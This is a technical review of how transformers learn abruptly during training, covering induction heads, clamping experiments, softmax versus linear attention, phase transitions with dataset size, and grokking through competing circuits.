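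Reddy's measures show what changed and when, but not what one part would have done if the others had already been in place. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by holding chosen activations at fixed values throughout training, a method they call clamping.

Their inputs came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each input showed two labeled characters and then a third of the same class as one of them, and the network had to give the third character's label. They reassigned the labels at random for every input, so memorizing them could not help. With five possible labels, random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The two-layer transformer soon reached 50% and stayed there, with a loss of ln 2. It had learned to guess between the two labels in the input, and this time the plateau does lie at the lowest loss this shortcut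 can reach. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

All the heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour, and their effects added up. The strongest head could reach 98% accuracy with the others removed, and the others could reach about 98% without it. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads as many heads that each grow gradually and add up to a sharp effect, which suggests that the sum creates the jump. Singh and colleagues then trained their network from the start with only one second-layer head active, and repeated this for each head. Every version learned the task somewhat later than the full network but still had a sudden drop in loss, which is evidence against that explanation for this network.

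They therefore looked for the cause inside a single induction circuit. They started from a toy problem in which the output is the product of three learned quantities. It is easiest to follow with three plain numbers, a, b and c, that must multiply to 1, so that the growth rate of a is bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, learning goes like this:

| Numbers still learning (the rest fixed at 1) | Time until the product reaches 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
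|---|---|---|
| Three | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Two | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| One | 0 | 2.2 |

The rise takes about as long in every case, but clamping removes the wait before it, which happens because a number gets almost no gradient while its partners are tiny. When only one number is left to learn, the error shrinks by a constant fraction at each step from the start.

Singh and colleagues first gave the transformer a perfect previous-token attention pattern, and the loss still dropped suddenly. When they clamped the whole first-layer computation, both attention and writing, the drop took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they clamped everything involved in finding the match, so that only copying was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start. When they clamped the copying instead, the loss plateaued briefly and then dropped over about 50,000 steps, and clamping the first layer as well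 made the curve close to smooth. They concluded that three smoothly evolving subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop: the first layer's attention and writing, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output.

Earlier work had focused mostly on matching and treated copying as easy. Singh and colleagues varied the data to check that matching and copying are distinct parts. Adding character classes slowed only the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the jump in the full network.

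"Smoothly evolving" is open to misreading, because each part evolves smoothly when the others are already finished, which never happens in ordinary training. There, the parts must slow one another down early on and speed one another up later, which is self-reinforcing growth. Taken one at a time, the loss curves of the clamped runs also fit a pure readout explanation, in which the three parts grow independently and the loss doesn't reflect their progress until all three are ready. But in that case the slowest part would take as long to form on its own as it does in full training, and Singh and colleagues found no such part. The first layer and the match formed quickly once copying was in place, copying formed quickly once the match was in place, and the subcircuits they isolated learned much faster than the full network.

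### Which part comes first

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, in their simplified setting, the parts of the circuit form in the reverse of the order in which they operate. They used a two-layer attention network on a similar task, with weights that start at zero and updates averaged over all possible inputs. They proved that 19 numbers describe the network's weights throughout training, whatever its size. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large, and these match Reddy's: one for attending to the previous token, one for matching and one for the output. When they trained only those three and held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner.

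The output number always passes 0.5 first, then the matching number and then the previous-token number. Reddy's equations, solved above, give the same order, with crossings at about times 11, 60 and 81. The output layer can start learning at once because an untrained network passes on an average of everything in the series, which includes a little of the right label. Once the output layer has learned to use that trace, the second layer benefits from attending to the right label. It can do so weakly because the untrained first layer already mixes a little of each item into the label that follows it. The first layer gets a strong training signal only after the other two layers have learned their roles.

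Their timing result explains why the wait is longer for a chain than for a single head. With N pairs in the series, the output number takes time proportional to N, while the other two take time proportional to N². For the single head, with the rest of the network in place, the wait grew only in proportion to the number of competing tokens. In the chain, two untrained steps each dilute the useful signal by a factor of about N, and both dilutions shrink the gradient for the match.

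In Howe's small transformers, by contrast, the previous-token head appeared well before induction, early enough to forecast it. The results probably differ because attending to the previous token was useful in Muşat and colleagues' task only as part of the chain. When it helps with something else, as it did in the artificial language that produced Howe's false alarms, the head can form early. The order in which components form therefore depends on the data, and no single component is a reliable early sign of induction.

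*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, comes closer to a standard language model. It used the usual language-model loss, −ln p, and data containing pairs of tokens that the network could memorize. Training restricted to four numbers, the earlier three and one for memorized pairs, closely matched unrestricted training. Memorization came first and slowed the induction head, because inputs that the network already predicts correctly no longer push it to learn anything else. If 10% of the queries involve rare tokens, and 10% of the remaining queries break the memorized pairing, the induction head receives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the push it would otherwise get.

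### Features that form while the loss is flat

The classifier's number ξ grows for most of the run with little effect on the loss. Parts of a solution also form in larger networks while the loss is flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search, in more than 18,000 runs of different sizes. In six of the tasks, the best achievable loss barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets and then fell steeply. The loss also stayed nearly flat and then fell steeply within single training runs.

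Naidu and colleagues then looked for the intermediate values that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition, the 1 that moves to the next column. For each value, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict that value from the network's activations. For addition, multiplication and a third task, the probes could predict values for the early positions of the answer before the loss began to fall. The researchers call these quiet features.

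To check that the networks used the quiet features, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random direction. Removing the carry lowered accuracy by 41 points in 16-bit addition, 50 in 32-bit and 75 in 64-bit. Removing the other addition feature, the next digit of the first number, had erratic effects, with no loss at 16 bits, a 93-point loss at 32 and a 6-point loss at 64. The evidence for quiet features is therefore strong for the carry and weaker for the rest.

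Their explanation is that these tasks are all or nothing. Each digit of a binary sum is 1 if the two input digits and the carry add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. A network that has the carry and only one of the input digits can do no better than guess. This explains the flat loss but makes it harder to explain why the carry appears early, since gradient descent changes only the weights that affect the loss. Either the half-built parts lower the loss by too little to see, as ξ does in Reddy's model, or the network needs them for the easier positions first. The second possibility fits the finding that features for early positions usually came first.

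Quiet features show that parts existed before the loss dropped. They are weaker evidence about whether those parts sped one another up, because Naidu and colleagues did not hold one feature fixed and watch the others. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss fell, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the networks had switched to a different representation.

### Induction heads in language models

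Nobody has clamped the parts of an induction circuit throughout the training of a large language model, so the evidence for these models is less direct. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identifies the training texts that contributed most to a model's induction heads and finds them spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared suddenly. When the researchers moved useful texts from well before or well after the jump into the 100 steps in which the heads emerged, those texts worked just as well. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the texts in that window.

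The paper calls this steady accumulation, which sounds like smooth growth measured through a threshold. The finding rules out a special batch of data as the trigger, but it doesn't settle whether a new mechanism formed or an existing one grew gradually. Reddy's equations assume the same data at every step, and their solution still stalls for 90 units of time and then finishes in ten. A steady supply of text can produce uneven growth when the effect of each text depends on what the network has already learned.

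Some attention heads grow gradually in the same models where induction heads form suddenly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown in the prompt's examples, in seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. Induction heads rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Both types use softmax attention, so softmax does not guarantee a jump. Accuracy on few-shot tasks began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept rising slowly long after those heads had levelled off.

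The heads that do the copying also change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three fairly small language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, and finds that most of the induction heads in the finished models appear within roughly the first 1% of training. But tracking only those heads is misleading, because a separate search for induction heads at every checkpoint found that the circuit's membership changed substantially during training.

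A head's weights may show little sign of its behaviour before that behaviour appears. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) examined a property of the matrix that produces a head's attention scores, using 22 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In finished models of this type, the property distinguishes previous-token heads from most others. Every head started at the level expected of a random matrix, and the distinguishing pattern appeared together with the head's behaviour rather than before it. Li also trained small two-layer networks with a penalty on the kinds of matrix they would normally use. The networks still formed induction heads, but by another route and after a significant delay.

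## What happens when softmax is replaced or rescaled

If softmax makes attention heads switch on suddenly, changing softmax should change that jump. Rescaling the scores that go into softmax can make the jump happen several times earlier. Removing softmax doesn't always remove the jump, but it changes how the trained network depends on the amount of training data.

### Rescaling the scores

Hoffmann and colleagues designed a task with images divided into four quarters. Two opposite corners show handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, and the other two show small pictures of clothing. If the digits match, the right answer is the type of clothing at the top right, and if they differ, it is the type at the bottom left. Training rewards only the final answer, so the network has to learn from that alone that the digits matter. A network that ignores them and classifies one of the two clothing pictures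 at random gets between 40 and 55% of the answers right, depending on how hard the pictures are. Hoffmann and colleagues counted a run as successful once its accuracy on new images passed 70%, which is impossible without comparing the digits.

With ordinary softmax, the networks learned to classify the clothing, stayed on a plateau for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then improved suddenly, if they improved at all. A ResNet, an image network without attention, learned both steps straight away. In a stuck transformer, linear probes could recover each digit from every layer but not which picture the digits pointed to, so the network represented the digits but had not combined them. Its early layers attended to the clothing and very little to the digits, whereas those of successful networks attended to the digits.

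These transformers normally divide their attention scores by a temperature of 8. Hoffmann and colleagues tried fixing the temperature at 1/3, and also annealing it from 1/3 to 8 over the first half of training. A third method, NormSoftmax, divides the scores by their own standard deviation whenever that is smaller than the usual temperature. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and two tokens' scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring token gets 1.06 times the other's weight after division by 8, but 2.7 times with NormSoftmax. For comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues also left the softmax unchanged and rescaled the gradients of the query, key and value matrices to make them less unequal.

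| Method | Successful runs | Mean epoch of the jump | Successful runs, harder task | Successful runs, varied learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, temperature 8 | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 36 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 36 |
| Annealing from 1/3 to 8 | 10 of 10 | 74 | 1 of 4 | 25 of 36 |
| Temperature 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 | 20 of 36 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 | 36 of 36 |
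| NormSoftmax with annealing | 10 of 10 | 17.5 | 1 of 4 | not reported |

The mean epoch covers only the successful runs, so the figure of 207 makes ordinary softmax look better than it was. Raising the temperature had the opposite effect, with six successes in ten at a temperature of about 13 and three in ten at 40. Accuracy after the jump was almost the same, at 89.5% with ordinary softmax and 89.6% with NormSoftmax. The changes therefore affected whether and when the networks found the solution much more than how good it was. Networks with ordinary softmax could still find the solution, and all four runs did so at every learning-rate schedule when training lasted 3,000 epochs.

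In the harder task, the digit and the picture in each row could swap places, so the network could not rely on fixed positions. Four runs per method are too few to rank the methods closely, but rescaling the gradients failed in all four, which suggests that their overall size was not the only problem. With ordinary softmax, most of the gradient for the key matrix came from the clothing parts of the image. Enlarging that gradient mainly speeds up what the network is already learning, whereas sharper attention also produced a larger gradient from the digits.

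Softmax clearly contributed to the plateau, but the one-score model predicts a much larger effect of temperature than the experiment found. If training moves a raw score that softmax divides by τ, the slope of the weight contains a factor of 1/τ, and each unit of movement in the raw score changes the softmax input by 1/τ. The wait is therefore proportional to τ². Lowering the temperature from 8 to 1/3 should shorten the wait 576-fold (24²), but the mean epoch of the jump fell only about threefold. The model assumes that the rest of the network is ready, while these networks also had to learn to recognise digits and clothing.

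The effect also appeared outside image tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on four numbers between 0 and 10. The correct output was the third number if exactly one of the first two was odd, and the fourth number otherwise. Three of five runs succeeded with ordinary softmax, four with annealing and five with NormSoftmax. When they trained RoBERTa, a language model, on Wikipedia, its loss still fell sharply with NormSoftmax, but earlier. In the image task, sharper attention sometimes removed the plateau completely. These results show that softmax can delay learning, but not whether a network without it would learn smoothly.

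### Removing the softmax

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and multiplies each token's value by its raw score, so the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Gopalani and Hu used it in a transformer with one layer and one head to rule out small softmax gradients as the cause of any plateau.

The network received 16 numbers between 1 and 16. Its first output had to repeat the first number, and each later output had to be the sum of the number at that position and the one before it, minus 17 if the sum was 17 or more. For example, the input 5, 9, 14, 3 gives 5, 14, 6, 0. Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the network had no fixed training set to memorize.

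The loss still stayed on a plateau and then dropped abruptly. On the plateau, the network got the easy first output right and then mostly repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs matched the next one. The internal vectors for the different output positions also became almost parallel, so the network barely distinguished between the positions.

To track attention separately from the loss, Gopalani and Hu defined a progress measure, the sum of the absolute attention values at the useful positions divided by the sum over all positions. For the third output, the useful positions are the second and third input numbers. The measure rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150 it increased noticeably while the loss barely moved.

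They then multiplied the attention values at the useful positions by a constant, from a chosen step onwards and for every output except the first. Multiplying by 10 made the network reach the solution sooner, whether the change began at the start or at step 25, 50 or 75. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 from the start prolonged the plateau considerably. Attention therefore helped to determine when the loss fell.

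Gopalani and Hu also gave a new network the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained one, held them fixed and trained only the later layers from scratch. These layers learned much faster and without a significant plateau. The plateau remained when the researchers supplied and fixed only the trained embeddings, or only the trained layers after attention. So the slow step was learning where to attend, even though the model had no softmax between the attention scores and the output.

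This result appears to fit a thresholded readout, in which attention improves gradually and the loss responds late, but the intervention cannot fully establish that explanation. Multiplying an attention value by 10 immediately strengthens its effect on the output, but it also strengthens the gradient that reaches the scores through it. The jump could come earlier because existing progress crossed a threshold sooner, or because progress accelerated. Applying the multiplier to a saved checkpoint without further training would distinguish the two.

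A network without softmax in its attention is still nonlinear. Gopalani and Hu's network kept layer normalization, which rescales each vector, and a block of units with a nonlinear activation function after the attention. It also applied a softmax to the logits to get its output probabilities. Even without softmax, the attention multiplies several trained parts. It computes a score from a query and a key, then multiplies that score by a value and an output matrix. When all the factors are small, each receives a weak training signal, as in the product of three numbers that Singh and colleagues used to explain the induction-head plateau.

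The length of the plateau depended heavily on the task. It was very short when the network had to copy or reverse its input, and there was no noticeable plateau when every output repeated the first input number. Gopalani and Hu also trained a softmax version on the sums of neighbouring numbers, and its plateau was longer than the linear version's.

Softmax can also make learning faster. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) trained a small two-head model on strings of 30 values, each +1 or −1. The correct answer was minus the product of two of the values, and the model had to discover which two. They did 50 runs each with softmax, linear attention, and attention that passes each score separately through an S-shaped function. With the very large learning rate that their theory prescribes, the softmax heads found the two positions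 within a few epochs in almost every run. Linear attention solved the task much later, and only in about half the runs. The S-shaped version stayed stuck in most runs. At a more ordinary learning rate, softmax learned gradually, and both alternatives still failed in more than half their runs.

Their proof explains why the flat part of the softmax did not hold the model back. With d positions and nearly even attention, the useful part of the gradient is roughly 1/d². The prescribed learning rate grows at least as fast as d², which cancels this factor and lets a single step carry the scores past the flat part. Such a large step is probably safer with softmax because its attention weights cannot exceed 1, while linear weights have no upper limit. A plateau in softmax training therefore depends on the step size as well as the shape of the curve.

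### Jumps as the amount of data grows

Lavie and colleagues studied how the finished network changes when it gets more data, which neither of these attention experiments tested. They looked at a copy head, another name for the previous-token head of an induction circuit, and used the language of phase transitions, which physicists developed for large systems such as magnets and fluids.

An order parameter is a number that summarises a system's state. For a magnet, it can be the extent to which the atoms' magnetic directions line up. In the simplest theory, each value m of the order parameter has a corresponding number S(m), and the system settles at the m where S(m) is lowest. The curve S(m) changes smoothly with temperature, or here with the amount of data, but the location of its lowest point can change in several ways.

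In a second-order transition, the order parameter is zero up to a threshold and then grows continuously from zero. Iron that cools through its critical temperature becomes magnetic in this way. A standard formula is

S(m) = (r/2)m² + m⁴/4,

where r depends on the temperature or the amount of data. If r is positive, the lowest point is at m = 0. If r is negative, the lowest points are at m = ±√(−r), so r = −0.01 gives 0.1 and r = −0.04 gives 0.2. The growth has a definite starting point but no jump. Near that point the bottom of the curve becomes flat, which allows larger random fluctuations and can give a warning that a change is near.

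In a first-order transition, two separate low points compete, and the preferred value jumps when one becomes lower than the other. Melting ice is the familiar example. Consider

S(m) = (r/2)m² − m⁴ + m⁶/2.

At r = 1 this equals m²(1 − m²)²/2, which is zero at both m = 0 and m = 1, with a hill between them. At r = 1.1 the lowest point is at m = 0, and at r = 0.9 it is at about m = 1.02. A small, smooth change in r therefore moves the lowest point from one state to the other. The low point at m = 0 does not disappear until r reaches zero, so a system that can only move downhill may stay there long after the other state has become lower.

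A crossover is a marked change that stays smooth however large the system is. Glass, for example, softens over a range of temperatures and has no definite melting point. A crossover can look fairly abrupt on a coarse plot. Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system has a true phase transition, so a sharp step in a finite experiment is only evidence for one.

Lavie and colleagues gave sequences of 25 random tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of five, to a single attention head. The correct output at each position was the previous token, or the sequence's last token at the first position. They described the head's attention with two order parameters, one for even attention to all the tokens and one for attention to the previous token. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, so fixing one order parameter also fixes the other.

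Their Bayesian theory calculates which attention pattern is most probable for a given number of training sequences, P, based on a prior preference for small weights and how well each pattern fits the data. They tested the predictions by training ten networks at each of 14 values of P between 1 and 800, for both softmax and linear attention.

Softmax attention stayed spread almost evenly until P was near 300, where the preferred pattern jumped to copying and the loss fell abruptly, as in a first-order transition. The formula for the softmax head shows why two low points arise. The preference for small weights penalizes the head by the square of the score lead that it gives the preceding token. Among 25 tokens, a lead of ln 24, or 3.2, raises that token's weight from 4% to 50%, and a lead of 5.4 raises it to 90%. An intermediate lead therefore brings a substantial penalty and still leaves much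 of the attention on the wrong tokens, while a large lead brings a larger penalty but nearly solves the task. The benefit of a better fit grows with the amount of data, and near 300 sequences it outweighs the extra penalty for the large lead.

Linear attention changed in two stages. With 20 sequences, it contributed nothing to the output. The theory predicts a second-order transition at about 23 sequences, after which the head begins to attend evenly to the whole text, and the trained networks clearly did this by 100 sequences. Attending evenly helps because it lets the head detect which tokens are common in the sequence. The copying pattern then grew gradually from around 300 to 400 sequences and was well developed at 800. Lavie and colleagues classify this second change as a crossover.

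The contrast arises partly because the two heads start differently. Softmax weights have to add up to one, so an untrained softmax head already spreads its attention evenly. A linear head can start with all its weights near zero and has to learn even attention as a separate step. The theory also predicts that, for long sequences, softmax needs less data than linear attention to learn to copy: roughly L(ln L)² for a sequence of L tokens, compared with L to the power 1.5.

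The networks that Lavie and colleagues trained with Adam matched these predictions closely, but the match for linear attention depends on which runs are included. The linear runs split into two groups, one of which got stuck at a higher loss, and the researchers reported only the lower-loss group. They selected runs by loss, not by agreement with the predicted attention. All of the softmax runs reached the best solution, which is a little surprising because a cost curve with two low points suggests that some runs should remain in the worse one. However, training adjusts about 100 million weights and does not simply follow the curve for one order parameter.

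The horizontal axis in this work is the amount of training data, not training time, and each point on the curve comes from separate networks that had finished training. The jump near 300 sequences means that networks trained on somewhat fewer end up with different attention patterns from networks trained on somewhat more. It does not mean that any one network changed abruptly during training. Similarly, a gradual change along this axis would not mean that each run was gradual.

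Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no early signal and that a capability which depends on one may be impossible to anticipate. Their evidence supports this for someone who trains a series of networks on growing datasets and tries to extrapolate from the smaller ones. Someone who follows a single run can still get a warning, because training can move the attention scores well before the loss responds, as it does in the one-score model. The theory doesn't rule this out, since it describes only networks that have finished training.

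### A softmax head that sharpens slowly

Softmax does not always produce a jump along either axis. Le and colleagues analysed a head that estimates an unknown cut-off α between 0 and 1. The head receives a list of numbers x, each labelled Y = 1 if x is at most α and Y = 0 otherwise. A good estimate is the largest number labelled 1. The head gives each number a weight proportional to e^(λY + μx) and outputs the weighted average. Training adjusts only λ and μ. Raising λ shifts weight to numbers labelled 1, and raising μ shifts weight to larger numbers.

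Suppose the numbers 0.20, 0.50 and 0.58 are labeled 1, and 0.70 and 0.90 are labeled 0. With λ = 8 and μ = 10, the head outputs 0.552. Doubling both gives 0.566, and doubling them again gives 0.577, close to the target of 0.58. The head uses the same rule throughout but applies it more sharply as the scores grow.

Training first corrects the ratio of λ to μ and then increases both. The increase gets slower and slower, for a reason that the formulas make plain. For a head that has seen very many examples, the remaining error is proportional to 1/μ. The effect of a small change in μ on the output is proportional to the spread of the numbers that the head attends to, measured by their variance, which is about 1/μ². Gradient descent moves μ in proportion to the product of the two, so

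dμ/dt = c/μ³, and therefore μ⁴ = 4ct + constant.

The scale μ grows as t^(1/4), and the error falls as t^(−1/4). In a numerical solution, μ first fell from 20 to 15.4 while the ratio was settling. It then rose, and μ⁴ increased almost perfectly linearly with time.

The error also fell gradually with more data. When Le and colleagues increased both the number of training tasks and the number of examples in each from 64 to 512, the error on long new lists fell from 0.160 to 0.027. Across this range, the error was almost inversely proportional to the amount of data, apart from a logarithmic correction. In the copying task, the same kind of attention had changed abruptly.

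Le and colleagues studied only large starting scores. They left small ones, where a softmax head would go through its long initial wait, for future work. Their analysis still shows that training can sharpen softmax attention without an abrupt change.

### Why linear attention can be both abrupt and gradual

Linear attention produced an abrupt drop for Gopalani and Hu and a gradual change for Lavie and colleagues. Some of the difference must come from the networks. Lavie and colleagues used a single attention layer with a simple output, without the nonlinear activation functions that follow attention in Gopalani and Hu's network, and they measured squared error. But the two results would be compatible even if the networks were identical, because Gopalani and Hu describe how a network changes during training, while Lavie and colleagues describe the network at the end of training.

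A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its strength is x = ab, the ideal strength is 1, and the network pays a fixed penalty for large weights:

cost = P(1 − ab)²/2 + (a² + b²)/2.

P stands for the amount of data, since more examples pull harder towards the ideal strength while the penalty stays the same. If the two weights start equal, gradient descent changes the strength at the rate

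dx/dt = 2x(P(1 − x) − 1).

The final strength is 1 − 1/P if P is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. The network starts with weights of 0.001, so x starts at one millionth.

| Amount of data P | Final strength | Time until x reaches 10% of its final value | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | never | never |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 46 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
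| 4 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

As the amount of data increases, the final strength grows continuously from zero, which makes this a second-order transition. Yet in each network that learns anything, the strength stays nearly flat for at least twice as long as it then takes to rise. The growth is self-reinforcing because x is a factor in its own growth rate. The toy model contains no softmax, and longer products of weights would give a sharper rise. A plot of only the finished networks would show a gradual change and miss the sudden rise within individual runs.

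The two axes are especially easy to confuse in Gopalani and Hu's experiment because the network saw new sequences at every step. It had seen 38,400 by step 150, so its loss could also be plotted against the number of sequences. But Lavie and colleagues' P is the size of a fixed training set, which each network finished learning from. A jump after 38,400 sequences in a single pass shows how quickly the network learned, not how much data its final solution required.

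The temperature experiments also concern training time. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the task and data the same and changed how quickly networks found the solution. Their results show that softmax can cause much of a plateau, while Gopalani and Hu's show that a plateau can occur without softmax attention. Neither finding contradicts a theory in which softmax makes the preferred attention pattern of fully trained networks jump as the amount of data increases.

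A network can improve abruptly during training without softmax attention, and softmax does not guarantee that it will. How softmax affects the wait before the improvement depends on the temperature, the learning rate and the task. The evidence that softmax matters is stronger for jumps that appear as the amount of training data grows. The copying experiment compared softmax with linear attention on the same task, and only softmax produced a first-order jump. But that comparison covers one small network and one task, and the decision-threshold head shows that softmax does not always produce a jump as data grows. When the loss still drops abruptly with linear attention, the cause must be something else, such as weights that multiply one another or the nonlinear layers that turn the attention's output into an answer.

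## Competition between circuits

A network can contain two circuits that compute an answer to the same problem in different ways. Its output then depends on their relative strength, and a small shift can change the answer. Researchers describe such circuits as competing. The network adds their logits, and both are trained on the same loss, so what one has learned affects how fast the other learns.

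### Two logits and one answer

Suppose a network has fitted its training data with a memorizing circuit, while a general circuit that applies the actual rule grows alongside it. On a new input, the memorizing circuit has no stored answer and happens to give a logit of 5 to a wrong one. The general circuit gives the right answer a logit that starts at zero and rises by 0.01 per training step. If these are the only two answers, the probability of the right one at step t is

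p = 1/(1 + e^(5 − 0.01t)).

| Step | Right answer's logit | Wrong answer's logit | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.7% | 5.01 | wrong |
| 280 | 2.80 | 5 | 10% | 2.31 | wrong |
| 499 | 4.99 | 5 | 49.8% | 0.70 | wrong |
| 501 | 5.01 | 5 | 50.2% | 0.69 | right |
| 720 | 7.20 | 5 | 90% | 0.11 | right |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | right |

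On a new input, the growing circuit overtakes the fixed one at step 500. The probability of the correct answer takes about 440 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, but the network's top answer changes in a single step. On a training input, both circuits favour the same answer, so its logit is 5 + 0.01t and the network is right from the start. A plot of accuracy would therefore show perfect training accuracy throughout and a late jump on new data.

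That jump looks sharper when the inputs differ less. If the memorizing circuit's logit were exactly 5 on every new input, accuracy would go from 0 to 100% at once. If the logit followed a bell curve across inputs with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy would take about 256 steps to go from 10% to 90%.

At step 500 the general circuit replaces the memorizing circuit in determining the answer, but nothing new forms. Deleting the memorizing circuit earlier would reveal the general one. At step 400 the whole network gives the right answer a probability of 27%, but the general circuit alone would give it 98%.

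The steady growth is the least realistic part of the example. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit only to the extent that this lowers the training loss, and the memorizing circuit has already removed nearly all of that loss. When the two logits add up to 10 on a training input, the gradient on either circuit is almost 150 times smaller than when they add up to 5. For a general circuit to overtake a memorizing one, something besides the fit to the training data has to favour it.

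### Grokking in modular addition

Grokking produces the same pair of accuracy curves over a much longer time. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers below 113, with sums wrapping back to zero at 113, so that 50 + 80 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on new pairs did not approach 100% until about 10,000 epochs. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights.

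The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles, and gives each candidate answer c a logit built from the terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k, which they call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right c, a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and every cosine equals 1. With equal weights on the five terms, the sum for 50 + 80 is 5 for the candidate 17 and about −2 for the candidate 18. When the researchers deleted everything except the key frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the network's output was only getting in the way.

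Once they knew the algorithm, they could apply the deletion test to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss, computed with only the key frequencies left in the logits, measures how well the general circuit does alone. Excluded loss, computed on the training data with only the key frequencies removed, measures how much the network can do by memorizing. They divided the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
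|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training loss stays close to zero while the network relies less and less on memorized answers. The total size of the weights shrinks smoothly during this phase, then sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the general circuit forms well before the jump and becomes dominant at the jump, when weight decay removes the memorizing components.

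Competition can explain why generalization comes so long after memorization, but the general solution can arrive abruptly even without that delay. The restricted loss, which measures the general circuit's own performance, bends when the loss on new pairs starts to drop. And when the network had enough training data to close the gap between training and test performance, both losses still fell sharply, some way into training.

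The measures also depend on hindsight. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. The measures here required the five key frequencies, which differ from run to run. Nanda and colleagues say they have no criterion for predicting when the jump will happen.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) repeated the analysis on a different task. The network was given two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and had to name the reordering that has the same effect as applying both in succession. It learned to represent each reordering as a matrix and to multiply the matrices, a method that includes the angle algorithm as a special case. Training again went through memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, as measured by restricted and excluded loss, though the phases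 overlapped. The jump again came during cleanup, after the restricted loss had begun to fall.

Their finer measurements show less gradual growth. The finished network used two kinds of matrix. The first is a single number showing whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, which is easy to learn but leaves 60 possible answers. The second is a four-by-four matrix that identifies the reordering completely. The network learned the first around epoch 250 and the second around epoch 50,000, and each appeared suddenly in the input and output weights. In a separate run, accuracy on new data rose in two stages because the network learned different matrices at different times. Such a second rise reflects a newly learned component as well as a change in the balance with memorization.

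### Efficiency and ungrokking

Neither of these analyses fully explains why training replaces a memorizing circuit that already fits the data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Their toy model adds the outputs of the two circuits,

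logits = w_G·o_G + w_M·o_M,

where o_G and o_M are fixed outputs of the general and memorizing circuits, and w_G and w_M are their trained strengths. The quantity that training minimizes is the usual loss plus α/2 times the sum of the squared weights. A circuit of strength w contributes weights with a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of P·w^(1/κ). P is the norm that the circuit needs at strength 1. The constant κ describes how quickly the output grows with the weights: in a simple network of κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ.

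Each circuit's strength is the product of two trained numbers, so a circuit that starts small also grows slowly, as in the self-reinforcing growth of chained attention layers. In the simulation, grokking appeared when the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. With a less efficient general circuit, the loss on new data never fell. When both circuits learned equally fast, that loss fell together with the training loss, without a delay.

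With each new training example, a memorizing circuit, like the lookup table in the opening section, needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logit, while the general circuit does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit needs the smaller norm. To test the premise, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit. As the dataset grew, the norm needed for the same logit increased in the memorizing networks but not in the others.

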